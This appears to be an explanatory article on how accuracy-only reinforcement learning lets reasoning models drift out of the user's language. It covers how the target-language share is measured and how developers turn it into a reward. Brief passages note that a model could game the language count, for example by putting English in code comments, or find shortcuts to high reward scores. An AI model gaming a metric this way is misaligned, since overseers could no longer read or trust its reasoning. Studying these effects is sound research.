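# The share of target-language tokens as a proxy for how a language model should behave

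## What behaviour does a reward for correct answers leave out?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering. Developers improve such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't specify how the working should read or which language it should be in. Someone who asks a question in Ukrainian can then get a correct answer with the working in English.

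Some developers have responded by also rewarding the target-language share, the fraction of the model's reasoning that is in the intended language, usually the language of the question. The share is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective, which is reasoning that the user can read and follow. No formula fully states that objective.

### Tokens, rollouts and advantages

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and this repeats. Some languages take more tokens per word than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek as in English across three model families. The text a model writes while working towards its answer is called its chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

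In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer to determine the reward. It compares the final number with the known one for a mathematics problem and runs tests for a coding problem. An accuracy-only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

A widely used training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of G responses, called rollouts, from the current model and compares each one with the rest of its group. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

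$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four of the eight answers in a group are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, within limits that keep each step small. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and don't change the model.

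GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out. It doesn't identify which part of the solution earned the reward, so it reinforces an opening phrase such as "Let's break this down" as much as the arithmetic step that made the answer correct.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the gap into symbols. Let *x* be the question, *z* the chain of thought and *y* the correct answer. The expected reward is the average, over questions, of

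$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The sum runs over every possible chain of thought. A Ukrainian chain, an English one and a string of gibberish contribute equally if the model writes them equally often and they lead to the right answer equally often. From this Sullivan and Koller prove that a run of accuracy-only training can take the model's text arbitrarily far from human language while the expected reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example texts, has a finite limit on that distance. The theorem concerns what training permits. Sullivan and Koller are explicit that RLVR does not by itself cause drift, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model.

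### What DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero

The best-known case of drift is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, skipping the usual stage of imitation. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags. The team put no constraint on what it wrote between the tags because they thought human patterns of reasoning might hold it back.

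R1-Zero did very well by the measure it was trained on. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. But the responses were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The team suspected that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

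Other reasoning models also mix languages in their reasoning. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a model answering an English question about how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model finds the least common multiple, 60, in English, switches to Chinese to look for further multiples below 100, and returns to English to conclude that the answer is one. Across 15 input languages, they found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and mixing increased as problems got harder. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. Wang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training signals generally apply to the answer and don't constrain the steps before it.

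### Why the language moves

Suppose the question in the earlier example, where four of eight rollouts were correct, was in Ukrainian. Six rollouts reason in Ukrainian, two of which are correct, and two reason in English, both of which are correct. Each English rollout has an advantage of +1, while the Ukrainian ones average (2 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 6, or about −0.33. The reward contains no term for language, yet the update makes English openings more likely and Ukrainian ones, on balance, less likely. The next group will probably contain more English rollouts, and if these again succeed more often, the model will shift further towards English. This shift comes from the difference in success rates. If rollouts in both languages were correct equally often, their average advantages would be equal and the update would not favour either language.

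*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), the most detailed study of the effect, prints two rollouts from a training run on Korean problems. The problem is to find the combined age of two brothers. The reasoning is in Korean in one rollout and in English in the other, but both give the answer 32 and receive the full reward.

English rollouts can succeed more often for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with reasoning. The obvious reason is that many models' training data contains far more English than any other language. When Wang and colleagues blocked every script except the Latin alphabet during the reasoning phase, accuracy on logic puzzles posed in Hindi rose by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Another reason is the token cap, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos note is about 2.4 times tighter in Greek than in English. A rollout that hits the cap before reaching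 its answer leaves the checker with nothing to grade.

The checker can also reject correct answers more often in one language than in another. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) ran an exact-match checker on answers that a more careful checker had already accepted. The exact-match checker rejected 64.2% of the correct Japanese answers from the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.2% of the English and 7.3% of the Chinese. Of the 308 rejected Japanese answers, 307 had angle brackets around the number. For the two other models tested, English answers were rejected most often. Training with a crude checker can therefore push a model towards or away from a language because of punctuation.

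### The collapse experiments

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for the outcome in which accuracy rises while the chain of thought reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training. To test for it, the researchers machine-translated GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They trained three small models on each translation using GRPO, with no reward for language. OLMo-2-1B's original training was overwhelmingly English, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B were more multilingual. The researchers recorded accuracy on translated test problems and the share of words in each language, excluding formulas.

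Six of the fifteen runs show the range of results on the GSM8K test problems. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the same model before training.

| Model and training language | Accuracy | Target-language words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 70.9% (+17.1) | 0.3% (−82.6) | 96.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 39.7% (+4.9) | 99.3% (+0.5) | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 62.6% (+6.6) | 96.4% (−0.6) | 3.3% |
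| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 74.6% (+16.3) | 84.1% (−10.1) | 16.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Thai | 68.3% (+31.7) | 8.3% (−78.9) | 89.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Chinese | 59.8% (+34.3) | 0.3% (−75.5) | 80.8% |

Llama abruptly switched out of Ukrainian between roughly the 100th and 250th training steps, and its accuracy jumped over the same period. On a sample problem, the model gave a wrong answer in Ukrainian at step 100 and the right one in English at step 200.

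The fifteen runs split into two groups. In seven, the target-language share ended below 15% and accuracy rose by at least 17 points. In the other eight, the share ended above 82% and accuracy rose by at most 16.3 points. A self-reinforcing process would produce this kind of split. The starting shares also fit this explanation. In the study's main table, every run that kept the target language began above 90%, and every run that lost it began below 88%, except OLMo on Korean. (An appendix gives a larger drop for Llama on Ukrainian, which would make that run a second exception.) If a model seldom answers Ukrainian questions in English, GRPO has few English successes to reinforce. When the researchers made sampling less random during training, so that unusual rollouts became rarer, Llama kept its Ukrainian share above 80%, but it was somewhat less accurate.

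How well a model knows a language does not fully predict whether it will keep using it. The two multilingual models kept using Chinese and Japanese, which are plentiful in training data. But Llama stopped using Ukrainian and kept using Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. With only one figure per pairing, it is hard to say how much of that difference would replicate. Llama's Thai run also suggests that accuracy can improve without language collapse, since it gained almost as much accuracy as the Ukrainian run and stayed mostly in Thai.

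Harder training problems can sharply reduce a model's use of the target language, even when easier ones do not. Qwen trained on Korean GSM8K alone still used 94.0% Korean words after 2,000 steps. When the researchers mixed in problems from a more difficult collection, SimpleRL-Zoo, the share after the same number of steps was 14.5%. Accuracy went from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on the harder MATH500 test. The researchers suggest that harder problems widen the gap between what the model can do in English and in Korean, and the advantage calculation depends on that gap. The Korean share also fell on general-knowledge questions in Korean, where it was 23.4% after the harder training and 71.6% after the easier training.

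Using a larger model doesn't prevent the loss of the target language. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on Chinese and Korean ended with target-language shares of 0.3% and 0.2%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed above 90% in both. The larger OLMo's results also suggest where the extra accuracy comes from. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 35.8% of the test items only when they were in English. After training, that fell to 9.9%, and the model could also solve in English 95.7% of the items it solved in Chinese. The study concludes that the model had learned to use its English reasoning on Chinese questions and had not become much better at reasoning in Chinese.

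In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found the same result with different models. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai problems with an accuracy-only reward. They counted whole responses rather than words, and a response passed if a language detector found only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer. The original models passed on only 6% and 8% of responses, and after training the pass rate was 0.00% in all five languages at both sizes. Average accuracy in those languages rose from 34.8% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 58.6% to 65.9% for the larger. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation, that responses in English earned more reward.

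Collapse is not inevitable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using rewards for correctness, answer format and finishing within the token limit. The share of its traces on Greek questions that were in Greek was 98.0% before GRPO and 98.2% after. They claim this only for training at their scale, a fairly short run that adjusted only a small set of added weights. The result is consistent with the account above, since a model that almost never leaves Greek has few English rollouts to learn from.

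### What "reason in the user's language" could mean

The word share shows that a collapsed model has changed, but it is harder to tell what the user has lost. The instruction to reason in the user's language can serve at least four purposes, and a model can fulfil one while failing another.

Most obviously, a reward for correct answers does not require that the user can read the text. When a trace switches to English, a Ukrainian speaker who knows no English can't read any of it. But text can also become unreadable while staying in the right language. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning, uncovered in an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, which includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Any word counter would classify it as English. They also trained small models on English GSM8K, some by RLVR and some by supervised fine-tuning, and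 had other models predict the final answer from partial traces, without the question. The RLVR traces were harder for Llama and Gemma to follow, but not for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. The readers in this test were small language models, so the results are indirect evidence about human readers.

A user may instead want to check the reasoning to see where an answer came from and whether a step is wrong. Readable sentences are not enough for that. One of Sullivan and Koller's Llama traces is readable but confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Checking also assumes that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, which fluent prose does not guarantee. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concede that their measure, the share of Greek letters, shows which script a trace is in but not whether a reader could follow it. Checking does not always require the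 user's language, either. A bilingual reviewer can audit an English trace for a Ukrainian question, and may prefer it if the model makes fewer mistakes in English.

An operator may also want a model to obey instructions about which language to reason in, even if the question is in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned four models with the same recipe, and all four then reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, they complied 62.5%, 44.8%, 0% and 0% of the time. A score based on the language of the question would rate the two models that never complied at least as highly as the other two.

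A reward for correct answers also leaves out good writing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) shows a Thai trace that is a jumble of Thai fragments, English words and formulas, even though the model's reward included a language check. Banning foreign words would cause the opposite problem by rejecting good writing, because competent writers borrow. Technical Greek routinely uses English terms, and it is fine for a Chinese trace to name Dijkstra's algorithm in Latin letters. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, examined more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that switches between languages that preserved the meaning were associated with correct answers, while dense switching was associated with wrong ones. That is a correlation, but it is enough to make "no foreign words" a doubtful definition of quality.

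All of these purposes are harder to reduce to a formula than correctness is. A program can check a mathematics answer against a reference value, but a readable explanation has no single correct version, and whether it is readable depends on the reader. Sullivan and Koller's theory compares the model's text with the full distribution of human language, which they treat as fixed but impossible to compute, so their experiments use other models as readers. Obedience seems easiest to score, since a program can detect which language a trace is in, but somebody must still decide how much borrowing an instruction to write in Greek allows. The DeepSeek team says that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that when a model assigns the reward, the model in training may find shortcuts to a high score. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the team added a reward based on the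 proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, which a program can count.

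## What does the share of target-language words measure, and what does it miss?

The language consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is a fraction, which the team computed for each chain of thought:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

If Chinese is the target language and a 200-word trace contains 180 Chinese words, the share is 0.9. Calculating the share requires rules for which parts of the trace to count, how to divide them into words, how to identify each word's language, and how to treat numbers and symbols. Research groups have chosen different rules, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

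### From a trace to a fraction

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes a full procedure for computing the share. The program first deletes the text that the model has marked as mathematics. It then separates words from punctuation, discards any leftover symbols, and labels each remaining word as Ukrainian if it uses Cyrillic letters and English if it uses the letters A to Z. In an invented example, the model writes "Отже, 2x = 64, тому answer дорівнює 32" ("so 2x = 64, therefore the answer equals 32") and marks the equation and the final number as mathematics. This leaves three Ukrainian words and "answer", so the share is 75%.

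A word that combines English letters with another script goes into a separate category. Such words form easily in Korean, which attaches grammatical particles directly to nouns, including borrowed ones. The study's results do not entirely match its description, though. After training on Chinese, its Llama model scored 94.1% Chinese words and 8.3% English words. These shares should not add up to more than 100% if each word has one label and both shares have the same denominator.

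Programs that count target-language words delete mathematics first because variable names and commands are mostly in Latin letters, whatever language the writer is using. Kirouane and Petrocheilos delete computer code for the same reason. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a longer list of exclusions for Chinese and English. They ignore function names such as "sin", single letters, and strings of two or three capitals, which usually name a line or a triangle. They also delete Greek letters as mathematical symbols. This works for Chinese and English, but it would delete the target language from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's data, where that language is written in Greek letters.

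Deleting code before counting can also remove real language. If a model explains a step in an English comment inside a code block, the explanation is deleted with the code, so a model could keep English out of the count by putting it in comments.

The share also depends on which part of the output is counted. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final answer line in Greek. Excluding that line from the count raised their Qwen model's measured compliance with instructions to reason in English from 44.8% to 49.5%.

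Some traces contain too little text to measure. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* omits a trace from its averages if only mathematics remains. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's test of language instructions, 5% to 9% of the responses from two of the models were too short to score.

### Labelling by script or by classifier

Labelling by script is fast and easy to check. It works well when the target language and its main competitor use different alphabets, as they did in the collapse experiments. But French and English both use mostly the letters A to Z, so a French trace that drifted into English would still look consistent. A Ukrainian trace that drifted into Russian would too, since both languages use Cyrillic.

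Script is also misleading when people write a language in another alphabet. Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, examined Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on social media. Their examples are in Latin letters, including "ye ek code mixed sentence ka example hai", in which four of the eight words are Hindi. A script rule would label all eight as English. It would likewise count an English word spelled in Greek letters as Greek.

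The alternative is a language classifier, a program that uses patterns in a text's letters to estimate which language it is in. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* uses one called langdetect, since its target languages include French and Portuguese. Classifiers need enough text to tell languages apart. A line containing only the word "Total" could be English, French, Spanish or Portuguese.

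Language classifiers have more trouble with mixed text. Srivastava and Singh ran five language identifiers, including langdetect, on Hinglish and compared their labels with those of human annotators. The programs disagreed so much that the same measure of mixing gave very different scores depending on which program's labels were used. A share based on a classifier's labels therefore includes the classifier's errors. The progressive code-switching researchers allow for these errors by accepting a response as consistent when at least 90% of its steps are in the target language.

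### How the unit changes the result

A sentence from Li and colleagues' examples can be 50%, 75% or 86% Chinese, depending on how the text is divided and counted. The sentence is "比如当 x = 0 时，因为除法会 undefined" ("for example, when x = 0, the division becomes undefined"). Without the formula, it has nine Chinese characters and the nine letters of "undefined", so it is 50% Chinese by characters. It has six Chinese words and one English word, so it is 86% Chinese by words. Because Chinese does not put spaces between words, a program that splits text only at spaces and punctuation would find three pieces of Chinese and one English word, or 75%.

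Tokens are convenient to count because the model already produces its text in them. But they give more weight to languages such as Greek, which takes about 2.4 times as many per word as English. Suppose a trace has 50 Greek words and 50 English ones. If each English word takes one token, the Greek words take 120 tokens and the English words take 50. The share is then

$$\frac{120}{120 + 50} \approx 71\%$$

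by tokens, compared with 50% by words. The result is the same if English words take more than one token each, since only the ratio matters. The difference also affects thresholds. A trace needs to be only about 79% Greek by words to reach 90% by tokens.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead divide the number of Greek letters by the total number of Greek and Latin letters. This avoids having to find word boundaries and does not depend on how a model splits words into tokens, but long words count for more than short ones. The measure also ignores other scripts, so a passage of Chinese in the middle of a Greek trace would not lower the score.

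The unit can also be a whole reasoning step. The progressive code-switching study treats each line of a trace as a step, has langdetect label it, and computes

$$\text{step-level share} = \frac{\text{steps in the target language}}{\text{steps that contain natural language}}$$

Steps that contain only mathematics don't count towards the denominator. A single borrowed term usually has no effect, because the line around it is still recognisably Thai or French. But a line of three words counts as much as a line of two hundred, so a long English passage could go unnoticed in one line. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check for this in their own model's longest lines, which averaged between 183 and 223 tokens depending on the language. It detected mixed languages in at most 1.6% of them.

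The coarsest choice is to assign one language to the whole response, which can fail badly. In the same study, the jumbled Thai trace mentioned earlier also contains Chinese, yet langdetect gave a probability above 0.999999 that the response was Thai.

Turning a share into a pass or a fail also discards information. Kirouane and Petrocheilos counted a trace as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek. None of the 5,156 traces from the original Qwen model met that threshold, but about a third of the letters in the median trace were Greek, because the model mixed Greek with English phrases such as "We need to answer".

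The position of the threshold can even change which method looks best. The progressive code-switching study compared three training methods by the percentage of responses that were both correct and consistent enough:

| Training method | At least 80% of steps in the target language | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Progressive code-switching | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| Reward for a whole-response verdict | 31.6% | 27.2% |

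M-Thinker, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Think Natively*, comes first at the looser threshold and last at the stricter one.

### What the share hides about switching

Two traces with the same share can be very different to read. One might contain twenty English terms scattered through a Chinese argument, while the other has a whole paragraph in English. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also counted switches, meaning every change from one language to the other in either direction. They gave a range of models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. The results for two of DeepSeek's models were:

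| Model | Tokens outside the prompt's language | Switches per problem | Problems with any switch | Tokens between switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.38% | 4.39 | 27.1% | 688 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.82% | 0.21 | 10.9% | 7,049 |

R1 is more consistent than R1-Zero when measured by share, as one would expect from a model trained with a language consistency reward, but R1-Zero switches languages far less often. Multiplying the share of foreign tokens by the number of tokens between switches gives a rough estimate of foreign tokens per switch, which is about 2.6 for R1 and 58 for R1-Zero. R1 seems to have used short English terms fairly often, while R1-Zero rarely left Chinese but wrote much longer foreign passages when it did.

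Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model always wrote its most probable next token. They note that their switch counts contradict DeepSeek's account, in which R1-Zero was the model with the mixing problem, and suggest greedy decoding as a possible reason. The DeepSeek team avoided greedy decoding when testing models with long outputs because it made them repeat themselves more and gave unstable results across versions of a model. The table is therefore weak evidence about which model mixes more in ordinary use, but it does show that the two statistics can rank the same traces in opposite orders.

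Kirouane and Petrocheilos added a switch count for a similar reason. A single ratio cannot show that a trace moves into another language partway through. They labelled the language of each sentence by hand in about 150 traces per condition. On Greek questions, the original Qwen model switched language 16.4 times per 100 sentences and OpenAI's Gpt-OSS 9.7 times. After fine-tuning, neither switched at all. Only one person labelled the sentences, but a few disputed labels could not explain a drop from 16.4 to zero.

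### Older measures of mixed text

Linguists call the mixing of languages code-switching or code-mixing, and they were measuring it long before reasoning models existed. A popular measure is the Code-Mixing Index, which Das and Gambäck proposed in 2014. *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) describes it as the first such index for social media, with the purpose of comparing one collection of mixed text with another. The formula is

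$$\text{CMI} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\max_i w_i}{n - u}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens (here, words and symbols in the text), *u* is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags, and *wᵢ* is the number of words in language *i*. If a text is 95% Ukrainian and 5% English, the index is 5.

The index is also 5 if the text is 95% English and 5% Ukrainian. It measures how mixed a text is, regardless of which language the user wanted. A model that wrote entirely in English would have an index of zero, the same as one that wrote entirely in Ukrainian. The target-language share is much the same calculation, but with one language counted as correct.

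Other measures depend on the order in which the languages appear. The Integration Index, or I-index, is the fraction of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes. In the earlier trace with 50 Greek and 50 English words, the I-index is about 0.01 if all the Greek comes first, because the language changes at only one of the 99 boundaries between words. If the languages alternate word by word, it is 1. The share is 50% in both cases. Another measure, burstiness, is near −1 when switches come at regular intervals and near 1 when they come in clusters.

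Researchers still report several of these measures together because each one reveals so little on its own. *CS-Sum* (2025), a test of how well models summarise mixed-language conversations, uses five. Its English–Chinese, English–Tamil and English–Malay conversations score almost the same for how evenly they divide words between the two languages, at 0.40 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the lengths of single-language stretches are far less predictable in the Malay set, which scores 0.64, than in the Chinese set, which scores 0.13.

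All these measures use only the language labels. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) describes this as treating a sentence as a series of language identifiers, without its grammar or meaning. Srivastava and Singh give the example of the Hinglish sentence "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge", which means roughly "Father will stay in the hospital now". Swapping the two English nouns changes the meaning to roughly "The hospital will stay in Father now". Every measure they tested, including those that depend on order, gives both versions the same score because the sequence of Hindi and English labels is the same.

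Three bilingual annotators also rated ten Hinglish sentences for readability and for how mixed they were. None of the measures tracked readability, and the annotators' own ratings of mixing were not significantly related to it either. Ten sentences are too few to establish much, and the annotators often disagreed, but the result does not support the idea that less mixing makes sentences easier to read.

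According to Li and colleagues, earlier research on language models called unintended mixing "language confusion", mainly in models that slipped into English while working in languages with little training data. The term treats any departure from the expected language as an error, and so does a reward based on the share of target-language words. The older measures describe how bilingual people write, and a high score on them is not a fault.

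### Why 100% is a doubtful ideal

Like the older measures, the target-language share doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. If a Ukrainian trace uses the Ukrainian word for "subtract" where it should use the word for "add", the share stays the same. Changing the final answer from 32 to 33 makes no difference either, because the program usually deletes numbers before counting. A trace can reach 100% with its sentences in the wrong order or without a valid argument.

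Names can lower the share even in ordinary writing. Srivastava and Singh give the example of an English sentence with three Indian names, about the cricketers Tendulkar and Kohli playing in Delhi. The Code-Mixing Index leaves names out of its denominator for this reason, but DeepSeek's formula divides by all words. Unless the program recognises names, a Chinese trace that mentions the Cauchy equation with "Cauchy" in Latin letters scores lower than one that doesn't mention it.

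Technical terms are harder to judge. Li and colleagues argue that "undefined" was the more precise choice in the sentence about division, since one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can suggest that nobody has defined the value yet. Precision is a weaker defence for other examples in their data. Chinese has a good name for polynomial long division, and it would serve a reader who knows no English better. The researchers suggest that the model may not have learned specialised vocabulary equally well in both languages. Whether such borrowing helps the model solve problems is a separate question from whether it helps the reader.

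Borrowed terms are common enough to affect the reported figures. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* found that even models that largely kept to the target language often used 15% to 20% English words. The researchers read examples and traced most of this to short English connecting phrases and to technical terms in Latin letters. Llama's Thai traces, at 84.1% Thai, could therefore be quite readable to a Thai speaker who knows the terms. A trace with a much higher share can be harder to follow. Suppose the only English in a 300-word Thai trace is the nine-word phrase "multiply by two because the order does not matter". The trace is 97% Thai, but a reader who knows no English can't follow the step on which the answer depends.

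## How is the share turned into a reward?

The share of target-language text affects training only if it changes the rewards that rollouts earn. Developers have to decide how much to reward use of the target language relative to a correct answer, and whether a wrong answer in that language can earn any reward. Published designs differ a great deal on both. Because GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, the size of a bonus is a poor predictor of its effect.

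### Adding the share to the reward

The most direct design is the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the team added the share to the rest of the reward. For a problem with a checkable answer, that gives

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + \text{share}$$

Every rollout with the required tags earns the same amount for format, so the calculations below leave that term out.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the question is in Ukrainian. A rollout that reasons in English and answers correctly earns 1 + 0 = 1. A rollout that reasons entirely in Ukrainian and answers incorrectly earns 0 + 1 = 1. The rewards are equal, so GRPO gives both rollouts the same advantage.

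DeepSeek also added the share to the reward for general questions, such as writing requests, where another model scores the response. The share's effect there depends on how widely those scores vary. If the scores of two responses usually differ by a tenth of a point, the share will often determine which ranks higher, but if they differ by ten points, it will hardly matter.

A developer can break the tie by multiplying the share by a weight λ below 1. A wrong answer then earns at most λ, which is less than any correct answer earns, whatever languages the two are in. The weight still affects how strongly GRPO reinforces each rollout. Suppose a group has four rollouts: a correct one in English, a correct one that is 90% Ukrainian, a wrong one entirely in Ukrainian and a wrong one in English. At λ = 0.5 they earn 1, 1.45, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.7375 and the standard deviation is about 0.542,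 so the correct English rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.7375) / 0.542, or about 0.48. The same calculation at other weights gives:

| Rollout | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% Ukrainian | +1.00 | +1.09 | +1.31 | +1.38 |
| Correct, English | +1.00 | +0.91 | +0.48 | +0.04 |
| Wrong, Ukrainian | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.44 | +0.04 |
| Wrong, English | −1.00 | −1.10 | −1.36 | −1.45 |

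At a weight of 0.5, training still makes the correct English rollout more likely, but less than half as strongly as it would with an accuracy-only reward. At a weight of 1, training also makes the wrong Ukrainian rollout very slightly more likely.

Some designs from 2026 still add a language term to the other reward terms. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a system that answers questions in other languages using English documents. Its reward has a language term with a weight of 0.5 and two terms, each with a weight of 1, that concern whether the documents support the answer. The researchers started with equal weights but lowered the language weight because the language term could dominate early training and lead the model to use the documents less.

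*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a yes-or-no check instead of a share. A response earns 1 if its script is consistent and 0 if it mixes languages, plus 1.5 times a score for how similar its meaning is to that of a reference text. The check is included because the similarity measure is multilingual and can give mixed text a high score. The paper calls the check a hard constraint, but because the two terms are added, a mixed response earns more than a consistent one whenever its similarity score is higher by more than 2/3 of a point. For example, a mixed response with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.35, while a consistent response with a similarity of 0.2 earns 1.3.

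### A small bonus for staying in one language

The French company Mistral used a much smaller reward for its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early experiments without a language reward, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages and used a classifier to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer, after removing formulas and code. A response earned a bonus of 0.1 if all three were in the same language. Correct formatting earned 0.1 and a correct answer earned 0.9, with a deduction of up to 0.1 for excessive length. A response with the wrong format earned nothing.

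Leaving length aside, a correct answer to a Ukrainian question earns 1.1 with Ukrainian reasoning and 1.0 with English reasoning. A wrong one earns 0.2 or 0.1. The bonus can therefore never make up for a wrong answer in a single comparison, but it can change which language earns more on average. Let *p*ₜ be the model's success rate when it reasons in the target language and *p*ₑ its success rate in English. The average rewards are 0.2 + 0.9*p*ₜ and 0.1 + 0.9*p*ₑ, so the target language earns more only if

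$$p_E - p_T < \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.11$$

If English reasoning is more accurate by over 11 percentage points, the English rollouts have the higher average advantage, so training favours them despite the bonus. When a developer instead adds the share with weight λ to an accuracy reward of 1, the accuracy gap must exceed λ for training to favour English. At a weight of 0.5, that is a gap of 50 percentage points.

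A bonus of this size can work in some languages and fail completely in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an accuracy reward plus 0.1 for output in the target language. On a multilingual mathematics test, the model reasoned in the question's language in nearly all its correct answers to French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai questions, but in 0% of its correct answers to Korean questions. The model might have produced too few Korean rollouts for the bonus to reinforce, or those rollouts might have failed too often.

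### Making one reward depend on the other

Progressive code-switching (PCS), the method in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, adds a language bonus only when the answer is correct. A correct response gets 1.1 if enough of its steps are in the target language and 1 otherwise. A wrong response gets 0.1, whatever its language. Any response, even a correct one, gets 0 if it has the wrong format or repeats itself excessively.

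With this design, the model gains nothing by writing a wrong answer in Ukrainian instead of English. Well-formed responses earn an average reward of 0.1 + *p*ₜ in the target language and 0.1 + 0.9*p*ₑ in English, where *p*ₜ and *p*ₑ are the success rates. Responding in the target language therefore earns more if its success rate is more than 90% of the English one. For example, if the model solves 60% of problems in English, it must solve more than 54% in Ukrainian. On problems it seldom solves in either language, the permitted gap between the success rates is much smaller in percentage points, so PCS allows a smaller drop there than Magistral's bonus does.

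Other researchers reverse the dependence and reward correctness only if the language is right. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small bonus constrains language too weakly. Their method, M-Thinker, gives −1 to any response in which a detector finds a language other than the question's, in either the reasoning or the answer. The penalty for the wrong format is also −1. A response that passes both checks earns

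$$R = \text{accuracy} \times (1 + \text{alignment})$$

where accuracy is 1 or 0. The alignment score, from 0 to 1, comes from DeepSeek-V3, which compares the intermediate results in the response with those in a correct English solution that the same model wrote earlier. A correct response in the right language therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a wrong one earns 0. A correct response in English to a Thai question earns −1, the same as a wrong one, so the model learns nothing from having solved the problem.

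Liu and colleagues use a milder version in their own method. A response that fails a check for language, format or repetition earns 0. A response that passes all three earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. A correct English response to a Thai question therefore still earns less than a wrong Thai response that passes the checks.

Rules like these work only if the model already uses the target language some of the time. If every rollout for a Thai question is in English, every rollout gets the same reward, so the advantages are all zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore first used supervised learning to fine-tune the model on about 20,000 correct responses in the languages of their questions. For each round of reinforcement learning, they kept only questions for which the model had produced between one and seven correct, consistent responses in eight attempts.

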